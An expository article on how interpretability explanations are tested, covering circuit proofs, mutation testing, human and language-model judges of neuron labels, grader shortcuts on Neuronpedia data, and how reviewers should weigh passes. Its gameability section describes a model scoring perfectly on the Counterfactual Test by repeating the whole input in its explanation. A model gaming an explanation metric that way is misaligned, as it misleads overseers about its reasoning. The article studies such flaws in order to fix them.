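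They also searched for inputs that made the difference as large as possible. If the search finds a difference of 2 and the proof rules out anything above 5, the true maximum lies between 2 and 5. Having both bounds helps distinguish a bad explanation from a weak proof. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the autoencoders did become less faithful there. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the upper bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive the synonym changes. The autoencoder may not be the only cause, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. Each proof covers one layer, because current tools can't follow a whole region of inputs through the full model.

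Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove similar statements about circuits in image classifiers. One kind of guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's for every image in a region. Another holds when the ablated components are set to any values they could produce for inputs in a region, which makes the choice of ablation less arbitrary, although both guarantees still require someone to choose the region.

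A certificate like this guarantees agreement, but several circuits can have one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output always equals x₂. One component passes on x₂, another passes on x₁, and a third computes x₁ XOR x₂. The first is a correct circuit by itself, and so are the other two together, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. Comparing outputs on all four possible inputs can't distinguish the two circuits, even though they take different steps.

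### Planting errors in the explanation

All these oracles can miss mistakes, and mutation testing measures how many. In software, testers make faulty copies of a program, called mutants, and count how many their tests reject, as Liu and colleagues did with Java programs. In interpretability, researchers can alter an explanation instead of a program. For the Mary and John circuit, they might exchange the roles of the name-mover and S-inhibition heads, leave out a group of heads, or claim that a signal carries a name instead of a position. Scheurer and colleagues' 24 orderings of a digit-adding program were mutants of this kind, and Geng and colleagues' edited circuits test faithfulness scores in the same way.

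Some alterations change nothing that matters. Changing "the head attends to the fourth word" to "the head attends to the word after the third" leaves the claim intact, so a test should accept it. Testers call such a copy an equivalent mutant and exclude it from the score. Suppose researchers write 20 altered explanations, 4 turn out to be equivalent to the original and the test rejects 12 of the others:

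mutation score = rejected / (altered − equivalent) = 12 / (20 − 4) = 12/16 = 75%

The four false explanations that passed the test are more useful than the percentage. If all four named the right heads but misdescribed what those heads do, the test is probably checking only where the computation happens. The score should also come with the test's results on the original explanation and the equivalent mutants, because a test that rejects everything would score 16 out of 16.

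Deciding which mutants are equivalent, meaning that no test could detect them, takes judgement. In one part of the simulator, 165 mutants survived every test Canedo ran. Canedo examined a random sample of 30 by hand and found that 2 (6.7%) were equivalent, which gives a plausible range of 2% to 21% for all 165.

The decision is harder for explanations because the usual definition of equivalence, which compares only outputs, is too broad. A program that gives the same output by different steps is normally just as good, but an explanation that describes quicksort as mergesort is false. In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, replacing the circuit that passes on x₂ with the XOR circuit would be an equivalent mutation by that definition. But if the original explanation says that the network obtains its answer by passing on x₂, the altered one makes a different claim. If two of the four excluded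 explanations in the example above are like this, and the test accepted both, the score becomes 12 out of 18, or 67%. Researchers who exclude every circuit with the same outputs therefore remove the mistakes that output tests are worst at catching.

The score also depends on who chooses the errors. Canedo points out that hand-picked mutants leave out the errors that the test's writer didn't think of, and recommends generating mutants mechanically. This is easy for a circuit, where a program can add and remove connections, and harder for a verbal description.

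### Tests whose expected answer moves

Canedo's study began with a surprising result from testing a simulator. Twelve sets of tests checked general properties on thousands of generated flights. Across 366 mutants in four parts of the code, these tests caught only 3 that the ordinary hand-written tests had missed. One reason was that some of the property tests took their expected values from the code they were testing.

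The clearest example concerns a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that an aircraft flies while it waits. The width of the pattern is twice the aircraft's turning radius, which grows with the square of its speed. A mutant reduced the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% too narrow:

(200 / 230)² ≈ 0.76

The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it still passed. It calculated the expected width from the aircraft's actual speed, so the mistake made the measured and expected widths shrink together. More test flights would not have helped. When Canedo took the expected speed from published aviation rules instead, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the code. When Canedo made the opposite change to a sound test, taking its expected value from the code, the tests no longer caught 4 of the 19 mutants in another part of the code. All the figures come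 from one simulator and one author, but Canedo predicted the effect of each change before measuring it.

The same mistake is easy to make in interpretability. Suppose somebody claims that the name-mover heads attend to the unrepeated name and copy it. A tester finds the name that the heads attend to most in each sentence, then checks that the heads raise that name's logit. The test passes, but it would also pass if the explanation said that the heads attend to the first name in the sentence, because the tester took the expected name from the model's own attention instead of predicting it from the explanation.

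To fix this, the tester can work out the expected name from the explanation before running the model. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the original explanation predicts attention to "Mary", and the altered one predicts attention to "John". The heads attend to "Mary", so the altered explanation now fails.

Learned translations, like those of Sutter and colleagues, can hide the same problem, because training adapts the standard of comparison to the explanation being tested. Researchers can check for this by training translations for several deliberately wrong algorithms in the same way. If the wrong algorithms also score close to 100%, a score of 100% for the proposed one is very little evidence that the network uses it.

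## People and language models as judges

When no automatic check exists, a person has to decide whether an explanation passes. Software testers call this person a human oracle. In interpretability, the person typically reads a description, such as "this neuron responds to song titles", and judges whether it fits some examples. Language models now do much of this judging, because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features and each one needs a label. Both people and language models can accept an explanation for reasons that have little to do with the network.

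### A neuron with three meanings

A plausible explanation can be wrong even when the pattern it describes is real. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and ran them through BERT, a language model from Google. They then looked at the ten sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the answer depended on the collection:

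| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Events introduced by a date |
| Novels | Somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who saw only one collection could have written a convincing label that failed on the other two. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per annotated neuron.

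They also asked annotators to look for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along random directions in BERT's activations. There was no reason to expect training to make these directions meaningful. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Because the annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, their judgments are no evidence that neurons are special.

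Most of the patterns the annotators saw in the sentences were real. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close neighbours. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so what those ten sentences share can depend on the dataset rather than the direction. Similarly, the most northerly towns in Italy are all Alpine and those in Australia are all tropical, but "north" means neither mountains nor tropics. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some words whose frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron in more than one dataset, so the neurons may still encode something. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

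### Asking people to predict

In a stronger design, people predict what the model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation. Whether their predictions are correct does not depend on how convincing they find the explanation. Researchers call a model "simulatable" if people can predict its behaviour in this way.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test with 32 undergraduates and two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the basic version, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They next saw the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. In another version, they had to predict how the model would respond to an altered version of an input they had seen. Hase and Bansal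 combined four precautions:

- The explained examples differed from the test inputs, so an explanation could not give away the answer.
- Participants first made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which provided a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half.
- Participants had to answer every question, so a method could not gain by explaining only the easy cases.

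The third precaution matters because people can often solve the task themselves. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who ignores the explanation and always gives the right answer will predict the model correctly 90% of the time. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, the same strategy scores 50%.

Only two of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit, and at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one. LIME's importance scores raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 points, from about 63%. The margins of error were around 9 points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict how much the explanations helped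 them with altered inputs. A combination of four methods was among the highest rated but brought no clear improvement.

A good explanation can also fail a prediction test. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and watch both the model's prediction and the explanation change. They still predicted the model only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help, even for linear models. Such a linear model adds up a weight for each word, so its weights are about as accurate as an explanation can be. The participants presumably could not remember or add up enough of the weights, so failure in a prediction test may reflect the reader's limits.

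More recently, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested the explanations that GPT-4 gives for its own answers. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |

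Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people anticipate the model. But the gain was about 14 of 700 answers, which could easily be chance. Confidence, meanwhile, rose by more than a point. The explanations seemed to help when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. In other cases, participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

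None of these studies tested a circuit. For the Mary and John circuit, a tester could ask readers to predict the model's answer after the S-inhibition heads receive a signal from another sentence. Questions about ordinary inputs would test only whether readers can predict the output, and they may be able to do that even from an explanation that gets the inner steps wrong.

### Language models in place of people

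Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth did this, and on the questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance when there are two possible answers.

A language model may also know too much to be a useful stand-in. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs. With only the task description and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. Somebody who always gave the right answer would score 50%, so a score of 70% means matching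 at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The language model may find the same texts ambiguous as the classifier does. Explanations added little, and their content hardly mattered. For the class "dentist", one method listed academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against the class, while another listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the set of classes that included "dentist". Differences between methods were clearer on a harder task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model's own knowledge was less useful.

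Poché and colleagues found that renaming the classes "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, to make the language model need the explanation, rewards explanations for revealing the hidden names. They wrote an explanation that only associated classes with words, such as Class 0 with "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such a baseline, using more of the classifier's errors and trying several language models, since one of the four they tested reversed the usual pattern.

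### How language models grade labels

Language models also grade explanations of individual neurons and features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the basic method, which has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages that activate a neuron strongly, with the activation on each token, and writes a short label.
2. A language model sees only the label and some passages, and predicts the activation on each token.
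3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This method is called simulation scoring. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in the version of GPT-2 it studied. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

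Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed several cheaper tests for sparse autoencoder features. The two most common are detection and fuzzing:

| Test | What the grader sees | What it must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a passage | How active the feature is on each token |
| Detection | The label and several passages | Which passages activate the feature |
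| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature |

A label can pass detection if it describes the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it, and can pass fuzzing if it names the right word but ignores the context. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. They also compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The people rated how well a label fitted a passage, so the comparison shows that the graders partly agree with human impressions, which the BERT study gives reason to distrust.

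The choice of passages affects what a grader can notice. EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose "stop" appears five times in 100 tokens of test passages, each time after "don't" or "won't", and the feature has an activation of 10 on those five tokens and 0 elsewhere. The broad label predicts these activations perfectly and scores 1. If five of the other tokens are changed to "stop" in phrases like "bus stop", the label wrongly predicts activity on those five, and its score falls to 0.69.

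Random passages rarely contain cases that would expose an overly broad label. They also rarely contain strong activations, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored features on an even mixture of top-activating and random passages. This mixture ensures that there is some activity to predict, but it does little to expose overly broad labels.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out how easily such a label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five top-activating passages, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is

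1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

A grader that applied the label perfectly would therefore almost never discover that half of it is false.

Huang and colleagues wrote test sentences for each label to find such errors. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active 64% of the time when a sentence contained something that fitted their label, and the text fitted the label only 50% of the time when they were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in a sentence with "Wednesday" but not in one with "Thursday". Higher simulation scores did not go with more accurate labels within this group, which is less surprising given that all the scores were between 0.8 and 1.

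Some labels are also too vague to check. Huang and colleagues cite the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could include or exclude question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to".

### Predicting activations without explaining their effects

A label can predict exactly when a feature is active and still fail to describe what the feature does. OpenAI acknowledged this from the start, with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

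Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels affect a model's output. They used interchange interventions, which replace activations in one run with activations from another. For example, a model that continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024" should answer "2001" if it receives the activations for the year 2000. On most tasks, swapping the chosen neurons had no more effect than swapping random ones. Neurons with labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen directly by how well their activations tracked the relevant words.

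The labels may be only partly at fault. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and even the best selections involved hundreds of neurons. The model probably spreads these concepts over many neurons, in which case no label for a single neuron could have passed.

Paulo and colleagues strengthened a feature while the model was writing, then measured whether a second model assigned the feature's label a higher probability after reading that text than after reading the model's normal text. Strengthening one feature made the model write words about reputation, although no simple description covered the inputs that activated the feature. Across features, this intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. A low fuzzing score is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a feature, because its effects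 may be easier to describe than its inputs.

### A grader that only counts marks

Labels can also get good scores because of the way researchers build the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint dated December 1, asks how well a rule can do in these tests without reading the label at all. The main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and scores. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature (positives) and five that do not (negatives). The score is the balanced accuracy:

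½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

Always answering "yes" gives ½ × (1 + 0), or 0.5, so 0.5 is the level of chance.

The problem lies in how the software marks tokens. In a positive, it marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. A negative has no activity, so the software marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software does not mark in the positives, so the negatives usually get more marks.

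Suppose a feature responds to fruit:

| Passage | Activations | Active words | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 positives like "fresh apple pie" | apple 10, pie 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 positive, "fresh apple tart" | apple 10, tart 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 negatives like "the train left early" | None | 0 | 2 |

The positives average two active words, so each negative gets two marks. A rule that answers "no" whenever it sees two marks accepts 19 of the 20 positives and rejects all five negatives. The rule ignores the label, so its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (0.95 + 1), or 0.975, even if the label were "tax law". For one real feature, number 24047, every positive had one mark and every negative had two, so the rule made no mistakes.

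This rule has to know how many marks the negatives carry, which a grader would not normally be told. Chen therefore looked for rules that use only the visible marks, and found two that worked well. One answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. The other answers "yes" if the marks form one unbroken stretch. Because Chen had chosen these rules after seeing the data, they might have succeeded partly by luck. Chen then fixed them, registered a test in advance and applied them to 500 new features:

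| Judge | First 500 features | 500 new features | 12 Gemma features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored language-model graders | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Counting marks, told the negatives' number | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

Both rules again beat the language models on GPT-2. Gemma, a Google model, was tested in only 27 runs, and the first rule's lead there could be anywhere from −0.134 to 0.171, so the comparison is undecided.

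Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction appears reliable, because a fixed version of the original software produced the same marks on every item and reproduced the stored order of the items. The exact version the website used is still unknown.

Other tests have similar weaknesses. In the stored GPT-2 data, 91% of the activating passages peaked on the middle token, because the software cut each passage around its most active token. Predicting activity only on the middle token would give a simulation score of 0.732. OpenAI's published data list the five top-activating passages first for each neuron. On a sample of 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five passages and none elsewhere scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not receive the passages in that order, so it could not have used this shortcut.

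### Did the shortcuts change any conclusions?

The graders may not have used the shortcut. Chen found that neither of the two main graders was less likely to accept a positive with the same number of marks as the negatives. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted positives with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other positives, but those passages may have been harder to judge.

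In a more direct test, Chen removed the clue by giving each negative the marks of a positive, which reduced the counting rule to 0.499, or chance. The balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, the other grader, changed by only −0.001, so its score evidently did not come from counting marks. Nobody could have known this from its stored score of 0.812, since a rule that ignored every label scored higher.

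The consequences for published comparisons are less clear. Researchers often use these scores to decide which of two autoencoders has more interpretable features, and a clue that helps both equally would raise the scores without changing the order. Chen removed the clue for one pair of autoencoders with a published difference, and the gap between them stayed almost unchanged. But the grader in this check had not reproduced the published difference even before Chen removed the clue.

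A preregistered test on 49 features compared simulation scores on the stored passages with scores on ordinary text. The rank correlation was 0.73, and the test did not show that the clue had reordered the features. When Chen added a clue to the passages for half of the features, their scores rose, but none of the 200 trials met the criterion for harm. The added clue barely changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering. The absolute fuzzing and simulation scores on these data are therefore suspect, but the published rankings are neither refuted nor confirmed.

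### What a grader's score has to beat

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a label. Let S be the best score achieved on the same items by any of a chosen set of rules that ignore the label. Then:

- score with the real label > S
- score with a shuffled label ≤ S

A shuffled label is the label of a different feature. The first condition rules out scores that could be due to how the test was built. The second checks that the grader's success depends on having the right label.

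The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, because 0.838 is below 0.969. To show that a grader can do better, Chen cut passages from ordinary text so that the highest activation could fall anywhere. On these passages Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, and rules based on position scored about zero. Jev's lead was less secure against a predictor given the true average activation of each passage, which scored 0.166. No grader would have that information, but the result shows how much of a score can come from recognising the right passages without finding the right words.

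Chen recommends that benchmarks:

- report the best label-free rule next to every score
- cut passages at random positions
- mark negatives in the same way as positives
- report how well a simulation predicts activations within each passage.

The conditions depend on which rules someone thinks to include in the set. They would also miss Poché and colleagues' empty explanation, in which they told the language model that Class 0 meant "surgeon". That explanation contains nothing about the classifier, but it would meet both conditions because no rule could do well without it and a shuffled version would mislead the language model. Detecting it requires a different control, an explanation that reveals only the answer format.

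### A definition of gameability

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give a formal definition of a score that rewards uninformative explanations. They study explanations that language models give for their own answers. The usual test inserts a word into a question and records two things:

- I is 1 if the word changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise.
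- E is 1 if the model's explanation mentions the word, and 0 otherwise.

In one example, a model had to judge whether a text supported the claim that a teacher wanted her class to enjoy a trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the model's answer, and its explanation mentioned the word. In another, describing a building as "greyish" changed the answer, but the explanation did not mention that word.

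A measure is α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though the model's explanations (E) are statistically independent of which words mattered (I).

The Counterfactual Test, an earlier measure, is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time, so the test is 1-gameable. Suppose researchers insert 100 words, of which 10 change the answer, and compare this strategy with a more selective explanation:

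| Explanation | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | Correlation of E and I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | Undefined, since E never varies |
| Selective | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 0.56 |

The Counterfactual Test gives a higher score to the explanation that omits what mattered. Siegel and colleagues prove that correlation-based measures are at most 0-gameable, so a model's expected score cannot be positive unless it mentions influential words more often than other words.

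Correlation also has the drawback of depending on how many of the inserted words are influential. If 50 of the 100 words changed the answer and the selective explanation still mentioned 80% of those and 10% of the rest, its correlation would rise from 0.56 to 0.70 without the explanations becoming more informative. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose F-AUROC, which is computed by prompting the model for explanations of different lengths and combining the share of influential words they mention with the share of irrelevant ones. F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable, and 0.5 is also its lowest possible value, so an uninformative explanation cannot score above the minimum.

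Their experiments check only whether a word appears in the explanation, so a model could mention an influential word while misdescribing its effect. A measure can therefore be impossible to game in this formal sense and still give a high score to a false explanation.

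## What a reviewer can conclude from a pass

Suppose a paper on GPT-2 small concludes, "The circuit recovers 87% of performance, so the model understands who receives the drink." Wang and colleagues reported that score for the Mary and John circuit. The conclusion is invented, but it resembles many real ones. A reviewer has to decide how far the score supports the claim about understanding.

### Four claims in one sentence

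The sentence contains at least four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the 87% supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| These heads matter on these prompts | Ablating the circuit, ablating everything else, and comparing with other circuits | In part |
| They compute a particular quantity, such as which name is repeated | Changes to activations whose effects this explanation predicts and its rivals do not | No |
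| The model works this way elsewhere | The same tests on other kinds of sentence, and on any other model the claim covers | No |
| The model has the concept of a recipient | An internal variable that follows the recipient across many kinds of sentence, and that the model uses | No |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. At the lowest level, association, researchers only observe that two things occur together. At the next, intervention, they change one thing and measure the effect. The highest level, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher level.

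In one example, the prompt is "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to". Researchers replace the output of attention head 9.6 with its output on a version with the names swapped, and the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary". This shows that changing the head's output changes the answer under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the result holds for every similar prompt, or that the head is "the mechanism", since other routes through the network may exist.

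Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the highest level because a claim of necessity is about whether a particular answer would have changed without the component. The boundary between this level and the one below seems less sharp for neural networks than for medicine, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one head ablated, whereas nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. The result still depends on what replaces the head's output and whether researchers let later heads compensate for the loss.

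A faithfulness score does not depend on how the author describes the attention heads, so checking the description requires a different test, such as a transplant for which two descriptions of the same heads predict different answers.

The fourth claim has a more basic problem. A model could score 100% on the original sentences with no concept of a recipient, because the recipient in them is always the unrepeated name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John took a drink from", the natural answer is again "Mary", but now she loses the drink. A model that gives the unrepeated name would answer this sentence and the originals correctly without distinguishing giving from taking. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a feature that seems to represent honesty. If the honest examples are also the formal ones, the feature could equally well represent formality.

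A better test would use sentences where the two differ, such as "John took a drink from Mary. The drink now belongs to". If GPT-2 small can't complete these correctly, the claim fails without any need to look inside the model. If it can, researchers could look for an activation that identifies the recipient in both kinds of sentence, and check whether changing it changes both answers.

Finding such an activation with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, would not be enough. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that identified parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. Other researchers found that similar probes could also learn arbitrary labels, and that removing the information the probes relied on hardly affected BERT's ability to predict words, so BERT may have made little use of that information even though its activations contained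 it.

### How often do papers say too much?

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the level of evidence each method could provide and the level the wording implied. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Typically, the paper described an ablation or patching result with words like "performs" or "the circuit". Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, 64%.

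These figures are rough. When seven language models repeated the ratings, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66% across them. Agreement about what the wording implied fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. They also rated "may encode" as if it said "encodes", and some authors probably use "the circuit" only as a name for the circuit they found. Without the cases that rested on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy, which is fair, since they compared wording with methods and did not repeat any experiments.

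### The probability that a passing explanation is true

Suppose the reviewer now has a precisely worded explanation that passed a suitable test. How likely it is to be true depends on how often the test passes false explanations and on how many of the proposed explanations are false to begin with. Assume that 10% of proposed explanations are true, and that the test passes 90% of true explanations and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 proposals:

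| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Pass | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Fail | 1 | 72 | 73 |

Only 9 of the 27 that pass are true, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to one third. A failure lowers it to 1 in 73, or about 1.4%. In terms of odds, a pass multiplies the odds of truth by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after a pass = (10/90) × (0.9/0.2) = 1/2

Passing a second test with the same pass rates would raise the probability that the explanation is true to 69%, but only if the second test's mistakes were independent of the first's. If a test passes true and false explanations equally often, a pass doesn't change the probability. This could happen with a label test if its graders relied on rules that ignore the label.

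Nobody knows the real rates. The false explanations in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* show that the test's false-pass rate is above zero, but not how high it is for the explanations researchers propose. Testing deliberately altered explanations can provide an estimate, if the alterations resemble mistakes researchers make. The starting figure of 10% is even harder to justify. It should probably be higher for an explanation that made several surprising predictions before the test, and lower for one that a program picked out of thousands of candidates.

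### Trying a hundred explanations

The second case needs its own calculation. Suppose an author tries 100 explanations, all of them false, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Suppose a researcher tries 100 false explanations on a test with a 5% false-pass rate. On average five will pass, and the researcher needs only one for a paper. A reviewer who reads only about that explanation and the test's false-pass rate will greatly overestimate the evidence. The problem remains if one of the 100 is true and has a 90% chance of passing. On average, the search will then produce 0.9 true passes and 4.95 false ones, so only about 15% of the passes will be true.

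An author who tests many candidate explanations can compensate by making the test stricter. If each of 100 false explanations had only a 0.05% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 5%. The author can also choose one winner and test it once on new data, where a false explanation would have a 5% chance of passing. Testing all the first-round winners on new data is weaker, because the chance that at least one of 100 false candidates passes both rounds is still about 22%.

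These calculations assume that the passes are due to luck, not to a flaw that both rounds of testing share. The candidates are also rarely independent. A hundred circuits that differ by one connection are closer to a single attempt, while a few very different circuits may give the author several separate chances to pass. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many explanations the author tried, how much they differed, and whether the author used the final test at all when choosing among them.

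### Numerical bars set in advance

One way to limit an author's freedom is to fix the pass mark before the analysis. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes four such bars and argues that a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form":

| What the bar compares | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The explanation's outputs and the model's | KL divergence below 0.0001 |
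| The explanation's weights and the model's, after matching up equivalent arrangements | Mean squared error below 0.001 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's activation | Correlation above 0.99 |
| Predicted and measured losses after ablating one component | Correlation above 0.99 |

Each bar is meant to catch a different mistake. For example, an explanation could reproduce every output but be wrong about which components matter, so it would pass the first bar and fail the last.

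McCann applied the bars to a small transformer trained to keep track of three types of brackets. The explanation missed the first bar by a factor of 1.74. For this task, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so the bar corresponds to a typical probability of 99.990%, and the model reached 99.983%. It is hard to believe that an explanation stops being correct somewhere between those two figures, which illustrates the strongest objection to numerical bars, that they can be arbitrary.

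The other three bars were too easy to pass within a single model to provide any evidence. The explanation was an annotated version of the model's own weights, so the difference in weights was zero by construction. For the two correlations, McCann had planned to predict the effects with attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut. Across five training runs, its predictions correlated with the measured patch effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, whose predictions must equal the effect of mean ablation apart from small numerical errors. This guaranteed a pass at the unchanged bar of 0.99, and the correlation rose above 0.9995.

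McCann acknowledges that these passes only check the calculations. The bars were more useful when McCann used the explanation of one model to predict component effects in separately trained versions. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, which fell short. These failures led to the paper's main finding, that separately trained models hold much the same information in coordinates that are rotated relative to one another. Without a fixed bar, McCann could easily have described a correlation of 0.69 as moderate agreement and not investigated further.

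The Mary and John circuit would have passed with a threshold of 85% and failed with one of 90%, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either. A score in that range also doesn't show that the test was hard, since a constant guess scored 87% on recovered loss for the bracket model that Redwood Research studied. Requiring the explanation to beat specific alternatives by a stated margin would be more informative. The author would also have to fix the ablation, prompts and prediction method in advance, because any of them can make a demanding threshold easy to meet.

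### Audits and checklists

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining the whole study instead of a few numbers. They start from the two contradictory accounts of group-operation networks that both passed peer review and that Wu and colleagues later reconciled. They propose a public platform for the replications, negative results and small criticisms that rarely become papers. Guidelines would develop from those discussions, and software would trace which claims depend on which evidence. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following a claim based on it would get a warning.

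"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The paper reports that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. In a comment on a forum post, a researcher reported testing the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovering only a fraction of the original logit difference. A reviewer who had read only the paper would not have known about this result.

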